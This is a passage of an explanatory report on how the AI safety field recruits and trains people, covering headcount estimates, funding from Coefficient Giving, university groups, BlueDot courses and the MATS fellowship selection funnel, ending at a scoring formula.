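# Building the AI safety field: how people are recruited, and why wider publics are hard to reach

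## What field-building is and how the AI safety field is staffed

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many people in the field worry most about catastrophic risk, which means harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. Such harm could occur because an advanced system pursues goals that nobody intended or because someone uses it as a weapon. Field-building enlarges or strengthens a field without directly doing its research or policy work. Field-builders recruit people, train them, fund their jobs and give them places to meet.

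Someone who runs a course that introduces future researchers to AI safety is a field-builder. Testing whether a language model deceives its users is research, drafting a bill on AI audits is policy work, and gathering signatures for the bill is campaigning. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists writing a curriculum, matching newcomers with mentors, managing researchers and planning events as typical field-building tasks. In *Field Building Projects*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, says it supplies infrastructure, lowers barriers to entry and makes educational material for newcomers. Some funders call the same work "capacity-building".

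Field-building overlaps with other kinds of work. 80,000 Hours also counts grantmaking and public communication as field-building, because a video or podcast is often someone's first contact with the topic. A professor who publishes papers and trains dozens of students does both research and field-building. Field-building differs from campaigning mostly in its goal, which is to increase the number of people who can do the field's work rather than to change a vote or a law.

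### From a small circle to government offices

In most accounts, the field's oldest organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. For years, people studied and discussed AI safety mainly at places like these and on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky started for people interested in reasoning well, who call themselves rationalists. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, supplied many of the early recruits and much of the money. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few dozen people worked full time on the problem in 2017.

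Ryan Kidd's route into AI safety was fairly typical of the time. He read LessWrong at school, helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland during a physics doctorate, and took an early online course on the subject. He then joined the pilot of MATS, a selective research fellowship in which newcomers do a project under a mentor. While there he sent one of the organisers a document on how he would improve the programme, and he has co-led it since late 2022. Asya Bergal, who makes grants for field-building at the foundation Coefficient Giving, tells his story in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

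Bergal also reports a 2023 survey in which her team asked 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on catastrophic risks to name the four main influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. Her team found some of the respondents through field-building organisations, which probably raised those shares. Most of the effects on careers date from 2020 to 2022. Her impression is that newcomers now more often discover AI safety directly rather than through effective altruism.

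*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a preprint from July 2026, summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. The summary describes a community of close-knit networks that rely on trust and reputation, with a good deal of influence on policy for its small size and some risk that everyone comes to think alike.

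AI safety institutions multiplied after 2016, the year the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley. Anthropic, an AI company whose founders came from OpenAI, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, both started in 2021. Within two years of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, governments had set up the British AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), an American counterpart and the European AI Office. In 2024, while the field was growing quickly, two of its pioneers stopped or changed their work. The Future of Humanity Institute closed, and MIRI turned from technical research to advocacy.

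### How many people work on it

The most widely used estimate of the field's size is about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). Stephen McAleese reached it in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) by listing organisations and adding up the estimated staff at each. He counted roughly 600 in technical work, meaning research on AI systems themselves, and 500 in policy, governance, forecasting and advocacy. His count for 2022 was 400, with 300 in technical work and 100 in the other areas. In *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023), 80,000 Hours also put the total at about 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000, and guessed that another 800 people held complementary roles.

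A rise from 400 to 1,100 in three years would be growth of about 40% a year, but some of that increase comes from better counting. Of the 489 non-technical posts that McAleese lists by organisation, about 290 are at organisations that existed by 2022, yet he had found only 100 such posts for that year. It is more plausible that the first count missed many of their staff than that those organisations nearly tripled in size. His fitted curves give slower growth of 21% a year for technical staff and around 30% for the rest. They understate growth because he assumed that every organisation had its present size from the day it opened, which makes the early years too large. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing AI safety research then, while his model gives 50.

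The headcounts are rough. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and called the result for each organisation "an intuitive guess". He estimates that Anthropic has 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, and acknowledges that he misses people at such companies who work on safety only part of the time. His count also leaves out academics whose research group is not on the list, but it includes bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, which study many harms of AI besides catastrophe. Three government offices, in London, Brussels and Washington, account for about 135 people, or one in eight of the total.

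McAleese's estimate of 1,100 may be too low. A commenter noticed that his figures for past years had risen with each revision, and inferred that the true number of technical staff might be 50 to 100% higher than his current count, or 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed the model for early years, which explains part of the increase without implying that the current count is low. A stronger reason for doubt is that 80,000 Hours' guide credits one training organisation, BlueDot Impact, with nearly 1,000 former students now in full-time AI safety roles. If the total were 1,100, about nine-tenths of the field would have taken courses from a single provider, so the two figures are very unlikely to use the same definition of an AI safety role. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in an undated comment that he was confident the number working on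 misalignment was "thousands rather than tens of thousands", and that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates that were still unpublished. The safest estimate seems to be the low thousands, with 1,100 as a rough count of people at the organisations McAleese could identify.

Research output has grown much faster than staff. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a preprint that classified accepted papers at a set of conferences, found 34 AI safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), with the sharpest change between 2023 and 2024. For machine learning as a whole, Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that the number of individual authors at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, rose from 9,617 in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025. This is a factor of 2.7, almost exactly the growth in McAleese's headcount. If the safety organisations only kept pace with machine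 learning while safety's share of papers quadrupled after 2023, much of the new work must come from people outside those organisations, or from a looser use of the label "AI safety".

The term "AI safety" is used broadly. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected AI safety papers using a list of organisations that includes Google Research and Meta as well as MIRI and Redwood. Exame's *IA cria nova frente de trabalho* (2026) reports LinkedIn's finding that job advertisements in AI safety grew 91% in a year, but the jobs it describes include checking whether a company's chatbot leaks confidential data. A count of people working to prevent catastrophe would include few of the people in those jobs.

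### One main funder

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its capacity-building team, where Bergal works, has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly with AI in mind. The team's biggest grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley research centre Constellation and many university groups. These organisations run much of a newcomer's path into the field, from the first student meeting to the first paid project.

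One obvious danger is that the money stops. Some of it did in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the Future Fund, a new and generous source of grants for the same causes, collapsed with it. A less obvious danger is that a single small team's mistakes spread across the whole field. If Coefficient Giving's staff misjudge which kind of person the field needs, the student groups, courses and fellowships may all select for the wrong kind, and an organiser who disagrees has few other places to ask for a comparable sum.

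Dependence also affects the evidence about field-building. Bergal's team ran the 2023 survey partly to evaluate its own grants. 80,000 Hours, a grantee, cites that survey as evidence that field-building works, and thanks Bergal for comments on its draft. The funder, the grantee and the evaluator are barely independent of one another, though this doesn't make the findings false, and Bergal is open about the survey's weaknesses.

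80,000 Hours thinks it plausible, though far from guaranteed, that a stock-market listing of Anthropic would lead to a surge of donations from its shareholders. The field would then depend less on Coefficient Giving, but much of its funding would rise and fall with the value of a company whose products it is supposed to scrutinise.

### The recruitment funnel

Organisers picture recruitment as a funnel: a sequence of stages from first contact to a job, with some people lost at each. In its simplest form,

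people placed = people reached × share who join × share who finish × share who are hired.

As an invented example, suppose organisers reach 1,000 students. Of these, 20% join an introductory fellowship, which is an unpaid reading course despite its name. Of those 200, 80% finish, and 10% of the finishers eventually find a job in the field, which makes 16 people. Now suppose the organisers raise one of these rates by five percentage points and leave the others unchanged.

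| Stage improved | Old rate | New rate | People placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16 |
| Joining | 20% | 25% | 20 |
| Finishing | 80% | 85% | 17 |
| Getting hired | 10% | 15% | 24 |

Raising the rate at the narrowest stage by five percentage points adds eight people, while the same increase at the widest stage adds one. In general, the gain equals the number already placed multiplied by the points added and divided by the old rate, so each point adds more people when the rate is low. This difference between stages disappears when the increase is proportional, because a 10% relative increase in the rate at any stage places 10% more people.

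A five-point improvement may cost far more at one stage than at another. The stages also affect each other. If a recruiter doubles attendance by offering free pizza, the finishing rate will probably drop. The last rate is partly outside the organisers' control. If employers have money and managers for only 16 new people, better recruitment improves the quality of those hired without increasing their number. That limit may be close, since two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that about 2,000 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the number of technical staff in McAleese's count.

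### The multiplier argument

Bergal gives the usual argument for why a capable researcher should spend time on field-building. She argues that spending a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the field for the rest of the friend's career nearly doubles the researcher's lifetime contribution, far more than the same time spent on direct work would add. Recruiting several people does even more. She also claims that many of the latest hires at the larger safety organisations would do more good by founding or joining field-building organisations. Her view is unsurprising, since she runs grants for such organisations, but the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who does not run such grants, agrees that people do too little of this work.

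Bergal names two premises, about how good the recruiter's own direct work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. Her phrase about the rest of a career implies a third, that there will be enough time. One reader of her essay, who expects AI systems to outdo top human experts by about 2028, guessed that half of those who enter the field in the next year would never catch up with the systems' research ability. Someone replied that many people, even some university students, go from first interest to useful work in under a year. That answers part of the worry, but if the reader's forecast is right, recruits still won't have the decades of work that the simple version of the argument assumes.

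How much a recruitment program adds to the field depends on what its recruits would have done otherwise. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this and argues that even a small influence would add many careers. Its example is BlueDot, which has nearly 1,000 former students in AI safety jobs. If the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to enter the field, they added nearly 100 careers, or about 14 for each of BlueDot's seven staff. However, the 10% is assumed rather than measured. If all of these students would have entered the field anyway, the courses added no careers.

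Some people fall between those extremes because they would have joined the field anyway, but later. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants in AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that having people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety had perhaps made her take it seriously six months sooner, and that it had led to a summer fellowship. Six months of a good person's work is valuable, but it is much less than the whole career that the multiplier argument credits to the recruiter.

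## Student groups and introductory courses

University groups ranked first among the career influences in Bergal's survey, but most are new. *AI safety university organizing*, a 2024 guide based on the views of organisers from 13 groups, estimates that there were about 70 worldwide, up from nearly none a few years earlier. Many began inside effective altruism groups and borrowed their methods. According to *AI safety university groups*, the main activity of the AI safety groups, the introductory fellowship, resembles a reading course on effective altruism that had already worked for about 50 campus groups.

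At Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022, a circle of about 15 people who met weekly to read papers grew within three months into two large organisations, Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment. More than 230 people applied for their introductory fellowship, about 130 enrolled, and about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote their account. Few groups could match this effort. More than a dozen organisers each gave over ten hours a week, nearly all the discussion leaders had done research on the topic they taught, and the Harvard group had its own office. Even so, more than half of the participants left, and attrition was worse at MIT, where the group had no office and started later in the term.

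### A student's path through a group

A student often first meets a group at a club fair, through an email or at a talk. Organisers use this step to gather names with little effort. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, describes collecting about 100 names at two club fairs for the group they founded at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. The fairs took a lot of time and often missed the most promising students, and notices in department newsletters worked far better. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv, two organisers at Georgia Tech in Atlanta, also rate targeted mailing lists above everything else. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative drew a median of about 45 people in person to its spring 2026 talks. Its organisers like talks partly because a newcomer can walk up and ask a question without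 committing to anything. Talks about the guests' own technical papers were too hard for most of the audience.

*AI safety university organizing* recommends an application form that takes at least 15 minutes, however many people a group accepts, because it puts off people who would probably drop out. The organisers who contributed to the paper also voted on a list of claims. Nine agreed and two disagreed that an introductory fellowship should accept fewer than half of its applicants. They were less sure what to look for in applicants. Three agreed and nine disagreed that talent should count for more than motivation, and all of them wanted to discuss it.

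Accepted students join a cohort, usually of six to twelve people, that meets weekly for about two months. One student-run course, *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, is planned as eight two-hour sessions. It begins by explaining alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Later sessions cover how developers train models on human feedback, how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, how researchers look inside a model, and how to limit the damage an untrustworthy model can do. Newcomers learn enough to follow the field's arguments, and organisers can see who attends regularly.

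Many participants don't do the reading at home, so the Harvard and MIT organisers lengthened each meeting to two hours and handed out printed texts to read during the session. UBC's cohorts read in silence for an hour, with dinner provided, and then talk for an hour. Georgia Tech's organisers set readings as homework in 2025–26, found that many fellows skipped them, and are considering going back to reading in the session.

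Organisers disagree about what to teach first. In 2022, many fellows at Harvard and MIT most enjoyed the recent work on looking inside models, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many others had dropped out. The organisers therefore planned to teach technical topics earlier. Georgia Tech's organisers are instead moving towards strategy and the reasons for worrying about AI at all. A student organiser at the University of Southern California, replying to the account by Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, reported that members there preferred coding assignments to conceptual readings, but that a good number remained unconvinced that advanced AI could threaten human existence this century.

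Alongside the course, organisers meet newcomers one to one. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative calls these conversations "probably your most underused tool", because someone thinking of leaving a default career has questions that blogs and speakers don't answer. Its leaders hold about four a week with new people. One of its success stories is Parv, who became an organiser within a week of having dinner with Yixiong. He later did a fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Lucy and Josh describe a recruit Lucy met by chance at a dance class. He later won places on two competitive fellowships, but he already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience, so the conversation may have made less difference than the story suggests.

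The most engaged students then go to a workshop or retreat of a few days, usually free and away from campus, where they meet researchers from companies and nonprofits. Organisers hope this will turn students' interest into a decision to work in the field. Kairos (2026), which runs such workshops, considers them the best way it knows to get people who have already heard of AI safety to work on it full time. Several participants at each of the two Harvard and MIT retreats in 2022 said they had become much more likely to pursue such a career, but they said so after a weekend among enthusiasts, and such intentions can fade.

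*Are we cooked?* (2026), a student's diary of a three-day workshop that the Harvard and MIT groups hosted in spring 2026, gives a more mixed picture. The writer, from Carnegie Mellon University, arrived believing that the world wouldn't end in five years and that students should stay at university and build solid foundations. One speaker asked the audience how likely they thought AI was to kill more than a billion people under various kinds of regulation. On the second day the student spent almost every minute from ten in the morning until five the next morning thinking and talking. The student still planned to go to graduate school afterwards, perhaps after some time at a company or nonprofit laboratory, but had changed beliefs more than plans. The student no longer thought a job at OpenAI was inherently wrong, and saw a real possibility that AI would automate research within a few years.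 For a couple of days after the workshop the student felt alone, and learned that others who go to these workshops feel the same. In the ethnography, Ahmed warned that people in this community may come to think alike, which is a reason to be careful with a format that surrounds newcomers with people who mostly agree.

Finally, organisers refer people to a bootcamp, a mentored project or a research fellowship, and some of these programmes rely on these referrals. ML4Good (2026), which runs short bootcamps, looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a university course or a local group's events. But most graduates of an introductory fellowship aren't yet good enough for a selective research fellowship, and few campuses have professors who could supervise them in the meantime.

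### Georgia Tech's results

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative gives detailed figures for 2025–26, which its organisers call an outlier year. It ran a technical fellowship and a policy fellowship each term.

| Intake | Applied | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, technical | 150 | about 58 | 39% |
| Autumn, policy | 94 | about 22 | 23% |
| Spring, technical | 88 | 68 | 77% |
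| Spring, policy | 27 | 21 | 78% |
| Whole year | 359 | about 169 | 47% |

The group took about 80 people in autumn and 89 in spring, so the acceptance rate rose mainly because fewer people applied. The organisers believe they missed several great applicants in the autumn because they lacked capacity. They also favoured people further along in their careers. Undergraduates made up 67 of the 150 applicants for the autumn technical course but only 18 of the 58 people accepted, and 13 places went to people who weren't students.

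By the end, technical cohorts had shrunk to about 50% of their starting size and policy cohorts to 85%. If everyone accepted turned up at the start, about 63 technical and 37 policy fellows finished. The 50% for technical cohorts is close to the 46% still attending at Harvard and MIT in 2022. The organisers now plan to favour in-person cohorts because engagement seems easier to maintain there, but their figures don't obviously support this. About 62% of the technical fellows met in person, against 37% of the policy fellows, yet the policy cohorts kept a larger share of their members. The two courses attract different people, so a fairer test would compare online and in-person cohorts within the same course.

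More than 15 members found paid fellowships or full-time jobs during the year. The placements and the 169 acceptances cover different sets of people, so the ratio of 15 to 169, about 9%, doesn't measure the share of fellows who go on to a career in the field. Members include organisers and people who took the course in earlier years. Parv, whose post at METR appears to be one of the placements, was already an organiser in 2024–25 and so isn't among the 169. People who took the course in spring 2026 have barely had time to apply for anything. The count also combines fellowships of a few months with permanent jobs. And some of the 15 would have found these positions without the group, since almost everyone in it who completed a competitive fellowship had shown an early interest in AI safety.

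About 40 people joined the organisers' self-study cohorts, which worked through a demanding technical curriculum with mentoring only on request, and 2 of them still work with the group. The organisers concluded that such a curriculum needs more contact, and they replaced the cohorts with workshops of two or three hours. UBC's experience supports this. Fifteen students there worked through similar material for four hours every Thursday evening, with a doctoral student on hand and free dinner. Few dropped out, although the students got only halfway through the first chapter. In an Australian course described in *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, participants paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back if they attended at least 10 of the 14 in-person sessions and completed a project, as 19 of them did.

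Research projects for Georgia Tech's former fellows did little better. The organisers expect publishable results from two out of six, and both took far longer than planned. The organisers also helped fellows propose projects to outside mentors, but none of the fellows carried on independently. Participants blamed a lack of time. The organisers think it was too easy to say yes and slack off later, and they aren't sure the problem is worth solving, because people who contribute to AI safety will have to show initiative at some point.

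### Interest without much action at British Columbia

Lucy and Josh hoped to get one to three students really excited about AI safety in their UBC group's first year, 2024–25. In the first term, 58 people applied for the technical introductory fellowship and the group accepted 32. About 50 people took part in its programmes over the year. Attendance was strong compared with other campus groups, perhaps because the group offered free meals, which few other UBC clubs do.

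The founders also measured whether the fellowship changed anyone's plans. In the first and last sessions, participants anonymously rated their agreement with "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI." On a five-point scale, the mean rose from 3.41 (22 responses) to 3.69 (16 responses), and the median was 3.5 both times. The mean would rise by about that much if four or five of the final 16 people each moved up one point.

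Even this small rise may not be real, because six fewer people answered the second survey. The two means correspond to totals of about 75 and 59 points. If the final 16 had all answered the first survey too, and the six who didn't answer again had averaged about 2.7 on it, the mean would have risen by the same amount without anyone changing their mind. The founders can't check this because they can't match each person's two answers.

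Josh had expected a much larger effect. He believed that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of causing extinction within a decade, and he thought many students put so little thought into their careers that strong arguments would be enough to redirect them. He suggests several reasons why this didn't happen. Careers in AI safety looked out of reach because paid posts are scarce and the group had no alumni in impressive jobs. UBC lacked interested professors, and Vancouver had no significant AI safety organisation. Some students faced financial or family pressure. Others may not have believed in the danger strongly enough to study unpaid while applying for jobs. Josh thinks it often takes months or years to absorb the arguments, so a course of seven weekly sessions may be too short.

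About seven of the group's roughly 50 former participants now work in AI safety, and Josh guesses that the group helped cause at least some of those decisions. That is about 14%, compared with Georgia Tech's 9%, yet he considers his group's effect modest. These percentages don't show which group does better, because they depend too much on whom the organisers count and how long they wait before counting.

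The founders also had trouble with the group's scope. They had defined AI safety broadly, to include bias, misinformation and deepfakes as well as extinction, and they think this helped to attract people at a socially liberal university. But members who cared most about extinction were consistently outnumbered, and most of the others wanted to talk more about present-day harms. The founders advise anyone who wants a group about catastrophic risk to start small, establish that focus and expand later. The broad definition may also partly explain the survey result, because a student who had decided to spend a career fixing biased hiring software would have scored low on a question about global catastrophe.

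Other organisers want to be open about catastrophe without sounding too gloomy. In the vote reported in *AI safety university organizing*, nine people agreed that advertising should mention catastrophic risk explicitly, and almost nobody disagreed. But eight voted against being as truthful as possible in outreach if that meant sounding "doomy", and about four voted for it. An organiser at the University of Buenos Aires commented that the group had at first said little about catastrophe and let the readings introduce it gradually. One regular, a physics professor, had come to learn how to reduce bias in her research. A gradual approach can bring in people who would have ignored a poster about extinction, but some of them may later feel that the organisers hid the real subject.

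### Central support through Pathfinder

Student groups lose their leaders to graduation every few years, and each new team has to relearn how to book rooms, write a budget and run a course. UBC's group survived the change. Its policy reading group averaged about five people a session under the founders, and *Fall 2025 AI Policy Reading Group Session 1* (UBC AI Safety, 2025) lists a full opening session with 18 people signed up.

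Kairos runs a programme called Pathfinder to support student groups. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that the programme would replace Kairos's earlier mentoring scheme and the grants that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had made to student organisers. Open Philanthropy said it generally likes to hand its small grants programmes to other organisations, but had previously seen no clear candidate to take this one on.

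Under the 2025 terms, a group receives $500 at first, then longer-term funding based on a budget that its organisers draft with a mentor's help. Kairos provides the money through cards with a spending cap, so that students don't have to receive grants in their own bank accounts. Some graduate students also receive a stipend. Organisers can attend workshops, join calls with their peers and use a library of guides. According to Topaz, applicants can be anywhere in the world, but they must help to lead a group or plan to found one, and know enough to explain the main risks to a beginner. Mentors typically need at least a year's experience of running a group.

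Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a term to more than 100. In 2026 Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to fund all its work for two years. The handover therefore moved decisions about individual groups to a different team, but the money still comes from the same foundation.

Money and mentors help only once somebody has decided to start a group. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, has found groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Its leaders think capable students elsewhere hold back because they would have to become "the AI safety person" on campus, often alone, and give up a lot of time. They plan to look for such students, persuade them to start groups, and perhaps do some of the early organising themselves.

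### Open online courses

Someone without a campus group can take a course online. BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at Cambridge and had 400 participants on its first AI safety course in 2022. Its *About us* page now says it has trained more than 10,000 people. The courses are free and take 25 to 40 hours, in one intensive week or part-time over several. Most people start with AGI Strategy, which covers where AI is heading and what would make it go well, and then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) The courses reach people far from the usual campuses. *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, for example, is by a participant who works on science and innovation in Nigeria.

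*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) gives completion figures for an older course. In that course, 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a project. The submission rate had been 36% in the previous round and 17% in early 2023. BlueDot rated 56% of the projects as high-quality, so 28% of all participants produced one. Jones suspects that more people kept attending through the project phase because they stayed in the same cohort, set themselves weekly goals and had templates to work from.

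Reaching a wide audience also costs money. For the same course, BlueDot spent about £228 on LinkedIn advertising for each applicant it accepted, and about £345 on Twitter. Reddit advertising cost more than £1,500 per application, and none of those applicants were accepted.

BlueDot Impact says that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. This is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Even if only half of the 10,000 people trained had graduated, a quarter of the graduates would be 1,250 people, but BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* puts the number now working on making AI go well in the hundreds. The 25% might describe only recent graduates, or include short-term roles and jobs that people later left. Without a definition of an impactful role, the figure is no better a guide to the courses' effect than Georgia Tech's 9%.

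### A few promising students or many

Organisers have too little time to give every newcomer much attention. The first recommendation of Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative is to build a group around a few exceptional people, because people need frequent contact before they consider a new career. Its leaders have four conversations a week, or about 120 over 30 weeks of teaching. That is less than one for each of the year's 169 fellows, but 20 chosen people could have six each. Kairos also typically concentrates on roughly the top 30% of those in Pathfinder, because it assumes that returns to talent are "heavy-tailed", meaning that a small number of people produce most of the value. It now estimates that its most promising participants begin to have an impact within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once expected.

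It is less clear how well organisers can spot these people in advance. Most of Georgia Tech's successful students showed an early interest, but organisers also give early enthusiasts introductions, projects and encouragement, which may explain some of their success. The organisers themselves say that raising someone's ambitions is often a self-fulfilling prophecy. They do not report how many early enthusiasts did not go on to succeed. Several groups together could test how much the extra attention matters by listing their most promising students and giving it to a random half.

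If a few people really are worth dozens of others, that is also a reason to admit more students, because turning away one such person is a much greater loss than wasting several places. Georgia Tech's organisers acknowledge that their selection is noisy, so they recommend running more introductory fellowships when there are promising applicants to fill them. Their course converted few of its participants but was very good at finding the people who would stay. In 2025 Yixiong and Parv estimated that fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members, but that more than 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members had once been fellows.

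The sensible compromise is to admit many people to the cheap first course, then be selective about who gets organisers' time. BlueDot Impact is moving in this direction. Alongside its open courses, its *Programs* advertises an eight-week, full-time fellowship in San Francisco for early 2027, with flights, housing and food paid.

Opinions differ on which students should get the extra time. Yixiong and Parv planned to shift effort from new undergraduates, who need at least two years to gain enough technical skill for industry, to graduate students, who mostly just need to change their research focus. An organiser at the University of Chicago defended working with new undergraduates. The group there gives first-year students their first research experience, which the organiser thinks can make them ready for a job in AI safety about a year sooner, though getting there still takes three years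 or more. That is too slow if AI transforms the world by 2027, but the organiser argued that student groups have most influence if there are five or more years left, and so should plan for that case. The organiser admitted to a bias, having always thought short timelines much less likely than most other organisers do.

*AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* proposes replacing much of the discussion in student groups with demanding technical projects, which would teach skills and make talented students easier to identify than reading groups do. Georgia Tech's self-study cohorts suggest that most students would drop out of such projects without close supervision, which takes organisers' already scarce time.

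## Research fellowships: selection and training

Research fellowships usually pay newcomers enough to do AI safety research full-time for two or three months. The best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), which Ryan Kidd co-leads. *Summer 2026* describes MATS's largest cohort up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. From autumn 2026, MATS runs three cohorts a year.

For winter 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $19,200 for 12 weeks, $24,000 of computing for experiments, and free housing and travel. Six months earlier, the stipend was $15,000 and the computing budget was $12,000. Fellows also get an office, weekday lunches and dinners, and at least an hour a week with their mentor, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who helps them plan the project and get past obstacles.

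Fellows learn mostly by doing a project. MATS divides its mentors into streams, each with its own research agenda. In one, the "megastream", Anthropic holds a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows try some out for about a week and list their preferences. In the second week they start on a project under the person who pitched it. In other streams the mentor sets the topic or works it out with the fellow. Fellows normally write a research plan midway and present their results at a symposium.

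Fellows have only twelve weeks to do research and need something visible to show employers or to win an extension. This favours small experiments with quick results over slower, deeper work. One mentor tried to counter this by choosing people who seemed happy to think for three months without producing much.

### How the programmes differ

Programmes differ most in who chooses the topic. At MATS, people apply to particular streams. At Pivotal, in London, they apply to mentors, and staff find that a good match can matter more than an applicant's overall background. ERA, in Cambridge, picks its fellows first and then finds mentors for them. In the *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), fellows spend two weeks exploring the field and then choose their own topic with a supervisor's help.

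Applying to mentors takes longer, but the applicant knows roughly what the work will be. A student who blogs as yeedrag applied to seven programmes in a year and disliked one that accepts people before assigning projects, because it might not have any interesting projects.

Kairos's Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is online, part-time and unpaid. It can grow more easily because it doesn't have to pay for stipends or housing. One round in 2025 took about 300 people. According to yeedrag, SPAR accepted about 18% of applicants in autumn 2025.

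AI companies run fellowships too. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot with a monthly stipend, computing credits and mentors from the company. Its fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they can study little that other outside researchers can't. Anthropic's fellowship is paid and in person.

| Programme | Length and place | Support |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, Berkeley or London | $19,200, housing, travel, $24,000 of computing |
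| GovAI, summer 2026 | 12 weeks, London | £12,000, help with travel, weekday lunches |
| ERA, winter 2027 | 10 weeks, Cambridge | £10,000, travel, meals in working hours |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 9 weeks, London | stipend, desk |
| OpenAI, 2026–27 | 21 weeks, Berkeley or remote | monthly stipend, computing credits |
| SPAR | part-time, online | mentor only |

GovAI and ERA both pay about £1,000 a week. MATS pays $1,600 and also provides housing, which is worth a lot to fellows who have to move to an expensive city for three months.

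Many fellows can stay on. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months and accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply for one. Pivotal offers extensions of up to 6 months and accepted about 90% of those who applied in its last cohort. The first selection therefore determines who gets funding for most of a year.

### The summer 2026 selection at MATS

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the number of people left after each step.

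| Stage | People | Share of previous stage | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | – | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 40.4% | 36.5% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 64.6% | 23.6% |
| Ranked by a mentor | 189 | 36.4% | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 66.7% | 5.7% |

The rates multiply to the overall one: 0.904 × 0.404 × 0.646 × 0.364 × 0.667 ≈ 0.057.

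At the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks, and a language model removed those who clearly fell short. At the second stage, a language model graded the applications against written criteria, and MATS mostly sent the highest scorers on to the mentors. At the third stage, applicants applied to individual streams. The 519 include some people who received a take-home task or whom a mentor ranked without any test. The 63 people whom mentors ranked but who got no offer went on a waiting list. Of the 2,077 applicants without an offer, 1,399 (about two-thirds) were eliminated at the two stages that relied on a language model's grading.

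These figures come from an unsigned website dated 10 May 2026. Attributing it to MATS (2026) is a safe inference, because it uses application records from five cohorts and mentors' private evaluations of fellows, and it includes advice on the next selection round. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* also mentions a "Sanyu-side AI labeling step", and according to MATS's staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar*, he runs the application process. References to a "project memory" and a file called CLAUDE.md suggest that an AI system did much of the analysis and writing.

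The commentary sometimes contradicts the tables. The text of MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* says mentors almost never ranked people from the lowest few tenths by score, but the table beside it shows that they ranked 19% of the lowest tenth and 30% of the third-lowest. The tables are more reliable, but they are sometimes inconsistent with each other too. The funnel has 804 people at the mentor stage, whereas MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* counts 1,059 who applied to streams, which would be 48% of all applicants instead of 36%. The numbers of applications and ranked people match across the pages, so the 5.7% is much more reliable than the rates for the funnel's middle stages.

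### Scoring one applicant

About three-quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, which means experiments on AI systems. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* gives the formula for their score:

score = 0.50 × research skill × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

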